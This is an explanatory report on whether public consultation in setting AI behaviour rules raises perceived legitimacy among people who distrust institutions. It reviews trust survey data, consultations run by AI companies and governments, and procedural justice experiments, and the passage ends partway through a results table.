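# Does Public Participation in Making AI Rules Build Legitimacy Where Institutions Are Distrusted?

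## Legitimacy, trust and participation: what the question asks

Public participation in AI rule-making means asking ordinary people how AI systems should behave before a government or a company settles the rules. The organisers may gather a few dozen people over several weekends, survey a few hundred before and after a discussion, or open a web page for public comments. Some expect to learn something, and others think people ought to have a say in the rules they live under. More practically, organisers also hope that people will accept a rule more readily if the public helped to make it.

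That hope is hardest to fulfil where people distrust the organiser. Someone who thinks the government lies, or that a technology company cares only about profit, might equally take an invitation to participate as a sign of change or as a trick. We need evidence to tell which is more likely, but the evidence is easy to misread because researchers use "legitimacy" and "trust" to mean several different things.

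### Legitimacy as a belief

A rule is legally legitimate if the right body passed it in the right way, morally legitimate if it deserves obedience, and sociologically legitimate if people believe it deserves their support. Hirschl and Hudson, in *A Fair Process Matters*, take this division from the legal scholar Richard Fallon, who described sociological legitimacy as support "for reasons beyond fear of sanctions or mere hope for reward".

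People's beliefs about a rule's legitimacy can easily differ from whether it is justified. Foreign drafters heavily influenced Japan's 1946 constitution and Germany's Basic Law of 1949, and the public took part in neither. A philosopher could object to both on those grounds, yet both now have wide support at home, as Hirschl and Hudson point out. A scrupulous process can also produce a rule that most people think was rigged.

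The question is whether participation raises perceived legitimacy among distrustful people. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a rule was made properly and deserves obedience, whether or not they like it. A rise in perceived legitimacy does not show that the rule is good or that the organiser has earned people's approval, because propaganda can raise it too.

### Four measures that can disagree

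Nobody can observe this belief directly, so researchers measure things close to it. There are four usual ones:

- Procedural fairness: how fair people judge the way of deciding, apart from what the decision was.
- Decision acceptance: how willing people say they are to live with a decision, above all one they opposed.
- Trust in the decision-maker: how much confidence people have in the government or company that decided.
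- Compliance: whether people do what the rule requires.

Compliance is the only one of these that concerns what people do, and it fits AI rules awkwardly. A rule about what a chatbot may say binds the company that builds it, so most people will never have occasion to obey or break the rule. For them, compliance means only not looking for ways around the rule, or not supporting a campaign to repeal it.

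An experiment by Hirschl and Hudson shows how the measures can diverge. They asked people in Australia, Ireland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to read five articles of an invented constitution, on topics such as free expression and term limits for legislators. Some respondents also voted on how each article should change, such as whether the article on the right to life should be stricter or more permissive about abortion. In a second round, which 1,150 people completed, one group of voters read revised articles that followed their wishes on all five votes, while another group read revisions that went against all five.

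The winners gave lower ratings than the control group when asked whether the text included their views, though they might have been expected to be the happiest people in the study. Support for the constitution among both winners and losers was statistically no different from the control group's. Feeling included is closely related to procedural fairness, and support is closely related to acceptance. A researcher who had asked only about inclusion would have reported that participation backfired, and one who had asked only about support would have reported no effect. A claim that a process "increased legitimacy" therefore means little unless readers know which question the respondents answered.

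### Political trust and how pollsters count it

Political trust is confidence in politicians, governments and public bodies, as distinct from trust in other people. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) compares political trust across countries in detail. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed people in 33 member countries and five candidate countries, mostly in the autumn of 2025. Respondents rated their trust in the national government from 0 to 10. The OECD counts 6 to 10 as trust, 5 as neutral, and 0 to 4 as low or no trust.

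On average across the member countries, 40% of people trusted their national government and 43% did not. A majority trusted it in only eight countries: Australia, Canada, Iceland, Korea, Luxembourg, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland. Most respondents answered online, and the pollsters generally filled quotas instead of sampling at random, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight.

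Switzerland ranked highest at 62%, followed by Iceland at 59% and Norway at 57%, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies from around the world*. The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership, an American organisation that studies the federal government, asked Americans the same question in the spring of 2026. In response, 27% said they trusted the federal government, the same share as in Latvia and one point higher than in Chile.

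Other pollsters word the question differently. Gallup asks whether people have confidence in the national government and records a yes or a no, as Our World in Data's *Trust in government* explains. The Eurobarometer, a regular survey across the European Union, offers the answers "tend to trust" and "tend not to trust". Someone who would pick 5 on the OECD's scale has to choose a side in these surveys or decline to answer, so it is unsafe to compare figures from different surveys.

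People's trust also depends on who is in office and on whether they feel heard. In the OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026), 69% of those who feel that the political system gives people like them a say trust the national government, compared with 22% of those who feel it does not. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's secretary-general, concludes in the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) that "governments need to open up genuine opportunities to participate".

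Giving people a say may build trust, but this gap of 47 points is weak evidence that it does, because people who already trust the government may feel listened to for that very reason. Supporters of a governing party are more likely than others to trust the government (54% against 28%) and to feel that they have a say (38% against 25%). In the regression analysis in the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), believing that the government would adopt opinions from a public consultation is associated with only 2.0 percentage points more trust in the national government, and this too is a correlation. Only 32% of people think that governments are likely to adopt such opinions.

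### Why high trust in an authoritarian state is hard to read

Most people in the countries above can tell a pollster that they distrust the government without much fear. In China, around nine in ten people say they trust the central government, which at face value would put China far above Switzerland. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) tested how believable such answers are. It surveyed 1,602 Chinese internet users in 2018, and 90.4% said they trusted the central government when asked directly.

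The researchers also used a list experiment, a way of asking a sensitive question without making anyone answer it openly. One randomly assigned group saw a list of four items (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police) and reported only how many of them they trusted. Another group saw the same list with the central government added. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who trust the government, which was 76.7%.

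A majority still trusted the central government, but the direct question overstated that majority by almost 14 points. In earlier list experiments that Nicholson and Huang review, the overstatement ranged from 4 to 28 points, so the same correction can't be applied to every Chinese survey. Fear is probably the main cause but not the only one. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust more than others did, which suggests that voicing distrust also breaks a social norm.

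Survey answers also depend on who respondents think is asking. In *The Autocratic Trust Bias*, Marcus Tannenberg used answers from more than 80,000 people in 36 African countries to test whether those who believed the government had commissioned the survey answered differently. He found that fear of the government had a substantial effect. The same problem would arise if an authoritarian government consulted its citizens and then asked them whether the process was fair.

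### Distrustful people and low-trust societies

A low-trust society is a country where most people distrust its main public institutions. In Greece, for example, 64% of people report low or no trust in the national government, 11% are neutral and only 24% trust it, according to the Greek news site ot.gr (2026). But countries with equally unpopular governments can differ a good deal in how people regard their other institutions. Three of the country profiles that the OECD (2026) published alongside its survey make a useful comparison.

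| Share who trust the | France | Greece | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| National government | 22% | 24% | 20% |
| Political parties | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| Civil service | 51% | 24% | 19% |
| Courts | 45% | 39% | 23% |
| Police | 65% | 44% | 32% |

The French mostly distrust politicians, but a slim majority (52%) trust their local government. In Greece, according to OECD figures, people trust the civil service no more than the cabinet. In Peru, the OECD found that none of the five institutions is trusted by even a third of people. A French government that wanted to consult the public could give the job to a body that has some public trust, while a Peruvian government would struggle to find one.

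A distrustful person in a trusting country is in a different position from one in a distrustful country. A Swiss citizen who thinks the federal government is crooked lives among people who mostly disagree, while a Peruvian who thinks the same of the government in Lima regularly hears others agree. Findings about distrustful individuals may therefore not apply to distrustful countries. For example, the OECD finds that people who trust their government tend to expect more good from its use of AI, but the same pattern does not hold between countries. Norway and Iceland are among the most trusting, yet over 40% of people in each have low confidence in how their government would use AI, while the French and the Greeks hold views close to the OECD average. Most experiments on participation compare people within a country, so applying their results to low-trust societies requires further argument.

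### Four ways to ask the public

| Form | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | A small group, usually chosen by lot | Hear evidence and deliberate over several days or weekends | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample | Answer questions, read a briefing, discuss, then answer again | A measure of how opinions changed, with no joint verdict |
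| Public consultation | Whoever chooses to respond | Send in comments or react to proposals | A mass of responses for officials to interpret |
| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | Vote on a set question | A count of votes, binding or advisory |

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are mini-publics, small groups of ordinary people who learn about an issue and discuss it on everyone else's behalf. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) describes one in Chile in 2021, when the Senate and a Stanford University centre brought 514 people together online for three days to discuss policy priorities. It also describes a 2024 public consultation in Finland, in which over 18,000 people submitted statements or reacted to other people's. Open consultations like this tend to attract people who already participate regularly.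 Some governments hold them mainly to satisfy a legal requirement, which the Bertelsmann Stiftung notes breeds scepticism.

Almost no one takes part in any of these forms except a referendum. Even 18,000 people is only about one Finn in 300, and the Chilean process involved fewer than one Chilean in 30,000. A referendum is open to the whole electorate, but voters can say little beyond yes or no.

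### The rules in question

AI behaviour rules set out what AI systems should and should not do. Some are laws, which legislators pass and regulators enforce. Others are company documents. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, which covers, for example, whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict and which requests it should refuse. OpenAI's staff write it and can revise it when they like. Voters can remove a government whose AI law they dislike, but they have no similar power over OpenAI.

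This limits what the trust figures can show. The OECD asks about public institutions and the media, and a person's trust in the national government may be a poor guide to their trust in an AI company. The figures are limited even for AI laws, because the OECD's detailed questions on AI are about how governments use it. The closest it comes to rules is a question on whether the national government would regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately, which 42% of respondents thought likely.

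### From the invitation to acceptance

For participation to build legitimacy among the wider public, meaning everyone who did not take part, a whole series of things has to go right:

1. A convener (a government, a company or an independent body) sets up the process and frames the question.
2. People join, by lot or by volunteering, whom outsiders can regard as speaking for them.
3. The participants get a voice, that is, a chance to state their views before anyone decides.
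4. The convener adopts, amends or rejects what they propose, and explains why.
5. Word of this reaches the wider public from someone they believe.
6. The public judges the process fair, and for that reason accepts a rule that many of them may dislike.

Distrust can stop participation from building legitimacy at any stage of the process. A suspicious onlooker may doubt that the lottery used to select participants was honest, or assume that the convener wrote the conclusions beforehand.

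A second study by Hirschl and Hudson offers some experimental support for the last two steps. They showed a complete draft constitution to people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, 1,299 of whom returned three weeks later to read a revised version. Some had been able to comment on the draft, while others instead read an account of how many people had commented and how carefully the drafters had handled the comments. Everyone saw the same revised text, which did not reflect the comments. Reading about the fair process raised support overall, but commenting did not (it raised support in Canada and lowered it in the United States). However, the respondents had little reason to doubt what they read, because the constitution was fictional and no government they distrusted had proposed it.

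## How the public has been consulted on AI rules

Hirschl and Hudson's respondents judged a hypothetical constitution. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have consulted people about real rules, through deliberative polls, surveys, a citizens' assembly and ordinary requests for comment. Most organisers wanted to know what people think AI should do. The published results seldom cover whether the consultation made anyone more willing to accept the resulting rules.

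### Early experiments

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public suggested and voted on principles, and researchers trained a model on the resulting list. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research that covers community governance of AI. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats the result as a step towards "a more democratic and participatory kind of AI alignment".

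The experiment shows that using principles from the public doesn't necessarily make a model worse. But a bias test measures only how the model behaves. To assess legitimacy, researchers would need to ask the people whose favoured principles lost the vote what they thought of the finished constitution.

OpenAI funded similar experiments under the name Democratic Inputs to AI. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that these faced shifting public opinion, biased selection of participants and difficulty combining views on polarising issues.

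*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) tested a process for writing policy with the public. Participants discussed an issue online, and software identified the points on which otherwise divided groups agreed. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, turned those points into policy clauses. Experts and members of the public revised the draft, and the process ended with a vote on it. This vote comes fairly close to measuring acceptance, at least among those who took part, but it doesn't show whether they would trust a company to apply the policy.

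### Meta's forums with Stanford

Meta has held a series of deliberative polls, called Community Forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In the October 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend considering 38 proposals about chatbots, covering questions such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot and whether users may have romantic relationships with one. Participants received briefing materials vetted by an advisory committee, talked in small groups over video and questioned experts. Software moderated the small groups by managing the queue of speakers and prompting quiet participants to speak. A control group of 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating.

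Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, call the results "generalizable to the general population" of each country, but their recruitment figures are a reason for caution. YouGov, a polling firm, interviewed 16,344 people from its opt-in panels, and about a third were interested in taking part. Of the 3,974 who then received an invitation, 39% completed the process. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education, and in the United States also by race, so the sample resembles each country in those respects. These weights don't correct for trust, so if people who dislike Meta ignored the invitation, the weighted results would still underrepresent them.

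Participants in every country rated the event 8 out of 10 or higher. Meta (2024) later called their input "important in shaping the ongoing development of our AI products and services", but did not name any change that resulted from it.

The next forum, in October 2024, included 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, and broadly supported personalised ones, according to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*. In November 2025 Meta asked 319 Americans about AI glasses and other wearable devices.

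The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared, across all three forums, the share of participants who thought AI had positive effects on their lives. The share rose in every country after deliberation. It went from 77% to 89% in Nigeria and from 76% to 88% in Turkey, but only from 63% to 64% in South Africa. Among Americans, it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023 and from 38% to 47% in 2025. The comparison includes no control-group figures, so something other than the discussion may explain part of the rise.

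More importantly, these are opinions of AI, not of who makes its rules. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still think that Meta should not decide what it may say. The American figures also suggest that a forum does little to change the views of the wider public. The 2023 forum had 393 American participants, but the new participants in 2025 arrived with a view of AI nearly 12 points less favourable than the 2023 participants had on arrival.

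The glasses forum bore more directly on legitimacy because it asked participants who should make the rules. After deliberating, 24% supported letting companies decide how people can use AI glasses in public, 39% supported letting governments decide, and 68% thought people should decide for themselves, in line with social norms. Yet support for having no rules at all fell from 36% to 24%. Support for letting companies decide on use in workplaces and schools rose from 23% to 34%, though half of the participants still opposed this. Participants therefore left an event organised by Meta wanting some rules but mostly unwilling to have companies write them. They were discussing how people use the glasses, not what Meta may build, but the results are still discouraging for a company that hopes to gain authority by consulting the public.

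Participants rated the process more highly. About 87% called the event valuable, and over 90% agreed that the online platform gave everyone an opportunity to participate. But one in five agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. These ratings measure procedural fairness and come only from people who stayed to the end.

### The Industry-Wide Forum and the Global Dialogues

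Also in November 2025, the Stanford lab convened a deliberative poll on AI agents with six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The poll, called the Industry-Wide Forum, had 503 participants from India and the United States. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy.

Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if agents had to get the user's approval before finalising an action. They wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and they preferred agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them from a user's language or location.

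In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the lab's director, James Fishkin, says that by involving the public "we're building trust". He may be right, but *People Shaping AI* and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* report what people want from agents and give no figure for trust in the six companies. Meta's account, updated in March 2026, also names no change that a company made as a result, though Meta promises periodic updates on how each forum is affecting its decisions. The lab planned a second industry-wide forum for 2026 with more companies.

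The Collective Intelligence Project, which seeks public input into AI decisions, contributed findings from the sixth round of its Global Dialogues surveys. Its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes the round as exploring how much people would trust agents and which trade-offs they would accept. Trust in an agent differs from trust in whoever sets its limits, which is the concern here. For example, a person might let an agent book a flight while believing that its maker is dishonest.

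### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's August 2025 survey dealt with the company's actual rulebook, although participants did not review the document itself. OpenAI reports in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries. A third lived in the United States, and the rest in countries including Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, which OpenAI had chosen in advance. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking.

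OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not endorsement of the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training used data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it ranked the answers. People may also agree with every rule in a document and still think someone else should have written it.

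A researcher and an automated system each drafted amendments from the disagreements, and OpenAI's internal reviewers chose among them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the exercise, describes three of the results. OpenAI adopted clearer wording that lets the model write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician, so long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. It deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported, because it wanted to work out safeguards first. It refused to allow more tailored political content, which many participants favoured, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. OpenAI's separate policy for election campaigns also bans individualised messages for distribution, even if a human reviews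 them.

In these examples, OpenAI immediately accepted participants' requests to state more clearly what it already meant, but postponed or rejected requests for the model to do more. The refusal may well have been right, since a survey of individual preferences is a poor way to find out what happens when a million voters each receive a message written for them. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own study. But a suspicious participant could fairly conclude that the company takes advice when doing so requires little change.

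OpenAI calls greater legitimacy "a key goal" of the work but warns that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough of it, because people find those parts harder to interpret. OpenAI also did not take the final proposals back to the participants, a step that Konya and colleagues' design requires, so the survey does not show whether people accepted the refusals.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version, though staff from across the company approve the final text. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that attempts to democratise alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". That is fair to OpenAI only if adoption means sharing the power to decide, since the company does report changing the wording in response to feedback.

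### A county assembly in Washington State

In the spring of 2026, Snohomish County, Washington, held a citizens' assembly on how the county government should use AI. Journalists had reported that city officials in the state were using ChatGPT to answer constituents' emails and draft policy, and two county councillors sponsored a resolution supporting an assembly. The organiser, the nonprofit Civic Genius, posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. It chose members from those who replied so that the group matched the county's demographics. Each member received $500, and the organiser provided childcare.

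Accounts of the assembly's size differ. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports 40 residents starting work on the weekend of 2 May, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who spent time with the group, gives 29, as does Mehr Demokratie. Dropouts would explain the gap, but none of the four sources mentions any.

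Over three weekends, members heard from experts, studied a list of the county's AI tools and acted out scenes, such as a heart-attack call to an automated phone operator that was slow to understand. They then voted anonymously on recommendations, and 35 received the 80% support needed to pass. Members asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer emails, to leave final decisions to humans and to set up an oversight board that includes residents. A recommendation to use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79%, which was one vote short in a group of 29.

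KNKX also gives a rare account of distrust inside a consultation. One member asked "Why are we here" after seeing how many AI tools the county already had. Another, Hillary Moralez, complained that officials had made many decisions without residents' input. Jessica Rhodes thought the facilitators were dismissive of environmental concerns. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations, which the facilitators eventually agreed to print as an appendix.

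The county executive kept its staff away from the sessions to protect the assembly's independence, a precaution that might reassure people who distrust the county. Several members disliked it because they could not question the people they were writing policy for.

By the end, some members still doubted that the county would take their work seriously, while others were optimistic. Theo Moriarty, a teacher, thought assemblies like this "could go a long way to forming a baseline of trust". Remarks from a handful of people can't show how common each reaction was or whether anyone's trust changed.

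The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations, and councillors told KNKX they would consider making some of them law. Assembly members presented their report on 8 July. Five days later, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reported that the council had recognized their work, though this does not commit the council to any action.

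### A national poll on Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 on predictive algorithms, the kind that help decide who gets a job or a home. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the law's proposals with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use AI.

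This is a better test case than a company forum in one respect, because legislators had already enacted the rules. But the state had postponed enforcement from February to June 2026, according to GovTech, a news site on government technology. A working group of business, education and consumer advocates convened by the governor then agreed on a plan to replace the rules, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. It would be hard to attribute any later change in public acceptance to a discussion among 254 people when organised interests were renegotiating the law at around the same time.

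### Official requests for comment

Governments more often publish a document and invite replies. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such rounds on AI.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | AI models that anyone can download |
| Open for | About nine weeks in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 | About five weeks in 2024 |
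| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| From private individuals | 161 of the 447 published | 1 | 241 |
| Government's reply | Interim response that linked concerns to measures | Final roadmap six days after closing | Report that did not show how comments affected it |

Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the comment period opened and did not attach it to the call for comments. Academics sent more than half of the replies. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but they found that the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

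Australia did more. Officials held a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 roundtables, then published a response that included their reasons for setting up a temporary expert group. The consultation coincided with the report of an official inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made Australians more willing to comment. This is conjecture, but if it is right, distrust can draw people into a consultation as well as keep them out.

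The two researchers conclude that the process in all three countries is "unlikely to build trust and legitimacy". They reasonably infer this from timetables, lists of respondents and official replies, but they did not survey anyone about trust. They also judge that none of the three governments was responsive, which understates how much further Australia went than Colombia. Australians trust their national government far more than Americans do, so the government that replied more fully had less distrust to overcome.

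### How much of this comes from low-trust societies

The evidence is narrower than the list of countries suggests. Meta's forums reached people in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa, and OpenAI's survey reached people in Chile and Mexico, but each time an American company ran the consultation, not the participants' own government. According to a government speech in the PDIS archive, Taiwan shared an assembly's findings with leading AI labs, then held a second assembly in partnership with OpenAI. Participants in the second assembly ranked competing values such as honesty and harmlessness, which again reveals preferences about AI.

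Among the low-trust societies covered here, the United States has had the most consultations, if trust is measured by confidence in the national government. But a resident of Snohomish County may distrust the federal government and still trust the county council.

### Who measured trust or acceptance

| Process | Closest published measure of trust or acceptance | Reported effect on rules |
|---|---|---|
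| Anthropic's public constitution | Participants' votes on principles | A model trained on the result |
| Meta's forums | Participants' ratings of the event | General claim of influence on products |
| Industry-Wide Forum | Participants' views on AI agents | None named by Meta |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | Respondents' trust in AI agents | Findings fed into the Industry-Wide Forum |
| OpenAI's survey | Participants' agreement with a model's reading of the Spec | Some changes adopted, others deferred or refused |
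| Colorado deliberation | None in Stanford's summary | None in Stanford's summary |
| Snohomish assembly | Members' votes, and interviews with a few of them | Council recognised the work |
| Three comment rounds | None; Aaronson and Moreno infer the effect | Expert group in Australia |

None of these measures records trust in the convener before and after the consultation, or people's willingness to live with a rule they opposed. They also leave out people who only heard about a consultation, who make up nearly all of the public. The processes can show that ordinary people are able to discuss AI rules, that they sometimes agree by large majorities, and that those who finish usually value the experience. The results are not enough to determine whether a consultation made a rule more legitimate to the wider public.

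The missing test would not be hard to add, because Stanford already surveys control groups before and after its forums. Those surveys could ask both participants and the control group whether they trust Meta to set rules for chatbots, and whether they would accept a particular rule they dislike. Comparing the answers would show how taking part affects participants. To learn how a forum affects people who didn't take part, Stanford could tell a random half of the control group what the forum recommended and what Meta did about it, then ask both halves the same questions.

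## How having a say changes acceptance of an unwelcome decision

For about fifty years, psychologists and political scientists have studied whether people accept decisions they opposed, though in settings other than AI. Their central idea, procedural justice theory, is that people judge a decision partly by how the authority reached it, so losers who got a fair hearing should accept their loss more readily than those who didn't. In Hirschl and Hudson's everyday example, you might be content to eat at a restaurant you dislike if your friends chose it after an open-minded discussion.

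The two classic explanations are control and respect. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, in *Procedural Justice* (1975), stressed control. Parties to a dispute can't dictate the verdict, but they can influence what the judge hears, and they value this because it may get them a better result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), put more weight on respect. An authority that listens to people shows that it regards them as full members of the group, and people care about this even when they lose.

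If people mainly want influence, a consultation achieves nothing once they find out that nobody will use their comments. But if they mainly want respect, careful listening and a civil reply could satisfy many people whose proposals fail.

Most of the research behind the theory concerns decisions about one person, such as a refused building permit. A rule about what a chatbot may say applies to everyone, and no user gets a personal hearing. Whether the theory works for policies at all is therefore an open question.

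### The outcome usually matters more

*Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports 27 experiments in Sweden, mostly with high school students, that tested the theory on collective decisions. In 18 of them, people gave their opinion on a proposal, such as banning religious symbols in local schools. They then read what the decision was and whether experts, politicians or voters in a referendum had made it. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a celebration, and varied how each class made the decision. Participants in all the experiments then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

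Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance in all 27 experiments, while a better procedure raised it significantly in only seven. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice as strong, which understates their finding because the gap was that narrow in only three experiments.

The figures from one experiment, with 312 adults recruited at Gothenburg's main railway station, show why procedure does so little. It compared a decision by referendum with a decision by expert administrators:

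- The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness went with 0.378 more acceptance. Multiplying the two gives 0.108. A tiny direct effect in the other direction brings the total to 0.097.
- Getting the preferred outcome raised acceptance directly by 0.323. It also made people rate the process as fairer, which added 0.074, for a total of 0.397.

Procedure affects acceptance only through how fair people think the process is, and this indirect route weakens its effect considerably. People who get the decision they wanted tend to think the process was fair, regardless of which process was used.

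One of the classroom experiments comes closest to a consultation. Outside experts made the decision, and only some of the pupils could discuss the proposal beforehand. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. With 118 pupils, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But another experiment, with 1,001 Swedish adults, about a local ban on begging, had a similar result. Deciding by referendum instead of by council vote raised acceptance by 0.024, compared with 0.416 for getting the preferred outcome.

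Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, are more optimistic about participation. They argue that a participatory process should be compared with ordinary decisions by elected representatives, not with an ideal in which losers are as happy as winners. Across twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden, respondents judged the participatory process fairer every time, even when they disliked the outcome. One scenario concerned a serious issue, a local reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees.

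These results are compatible with the Swedish ones because Werner and Marien report perceived fairness, not acceptance. The referendum in the begging experiment also made the process seem fairer, but it didn't make people much more willing to accept the result. An organiser who asks participants only whether a consultation was fair will therefore tend to overestimate how much it increased acceptance.

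Esaiasson and colleagues studied single decisions, but they accept that fair treatment may build trust in an authority over many decisions. They also cite experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which procedure made no difference when respondents considered the issue important. This suggests that procedure might matter more for rules people have no strong feelings about, and a document as long as OpenAI's Model Spec probably contains many of these. A consultation is less likely to reconcile people to rules on erotica or political persuasion, where the outcome matters to them.

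### What taking part does to participants

Participation could build acceptance by changing the people who take part or by changing what onlookers think of the process. Researchers know much more about the effects on participants. *A meta-analysis of the effects of democratic innovations on citizens*, by Theuwis, Jacobs and van Ham, covers 100 quantitative studies of these effects published between 1980 and 2020.

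*Innovations in Democratic Governance* (Michels, 2011) reviewed citizen participation in Western countries and found several benefits, but only for those who took part. Because few people do, Michels considered the case for benefits to individuals much stronger than the case for benefits to democracy. *Small Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet) reviewed 60 studies, published from 1999 to 2018, on lasting effects on members of mini-publics and any effects on everyone else. The evidence for most of these effects was still tentative.

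People who join a consultation may already be better disposed towards the authorities, which makes it hard to tell whether taking part changed their attitudes. Lisbon's citizens' assembly offered a way round this problem because the city selected participants at random. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* reports that two full days in the assembly increased people's political knowledge and their external efficacy, which is the belief that the political system responds to people like them. This belief is not the same as accepting a disappointing decision, though it might well make people more willing to do so.

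A German study examined a much lighter form of participation. In autumn 2017, Bonn, Moers and the Ehrenfeld district of Cologne asked residents for ideas about cycling, according to the project page of DIID, a research institute in Düsseldorf. Residents could post proposals on a website, comment on them and rate them. The researchers surveyed nearly 600 participants afterwards, and one of them summarises the results in Policy & Internet's *Do online consultations make citizens more satisfied with local democracy?*

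Many participants came to view the mayor, the administration and local politics more favourably. This change depended most on whether they expected local politicians to take the proposals seriously and act on them. The result mattered more than the process, which fits Thibaut and Walker's explanation better than Lind and Tyler's. It also means that some of the goodwill came from expecting results that the towns had yet to deliver.

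People who had made many proposals were less satisfied on average, probably because they had expected more to come of their efforts. People who visited the website without proposing anything were also less satisfied, mainly because the whole process took place online. Yet almost half of the respondents would not have taken part if they'd had to attend in person. A company that consults its users online would likewise reach more people, but those who contribute most might be the least satisfied.

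The German survey had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change came from taking part. To measure that, researchers need to decide at random who participates.

### Taking part versus hearing about it

In 2021, Hirschl and Hudson ran two experiments on invented constitutions across six countries to find out whether support comes from participating or from the impression that the process was fair.

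They measured legitimacy by asking respondents several questions about support, including whether the constitution included their views, whether it expressed the people's values, whether people should follow it even if they disagreed with it, and whether it must be upheld in all circumstances. They combined the answers into a single score, using a statistical model that treats them as signs of one underlying attitude. They also asked for a rating from 1 to 10.

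The first experiment used five short articles, and the second used a full constitution of nearly 8,000 words, adapted from a draft that Iceland crowdsourced in 2011. The last column gives each group's support score relative to its control group.

| Experiment | Group | First round | Second round | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five articles | Votes followed | Voted on how each article should change | Saw every vote obeyed | −0.11 |
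| Five articles | Votes defied | Voted | Saw every vote reversed | −0.08 |
| Five articles | Mixed result | Voted | Saw random revisions | −0.18 |
| Five articles | Fair-process account | Read the articles | Read the account and random revisions | −0.16 |
| Full text | Commented | Commented on the draft | Read the revised text | −0.07 |
| Full text | Fair-process account | Read the draft | Read the account and the revised text | +0.25 |
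| Full text | Both | Commented on the draft | Read the account and the revised text | +0.04 |

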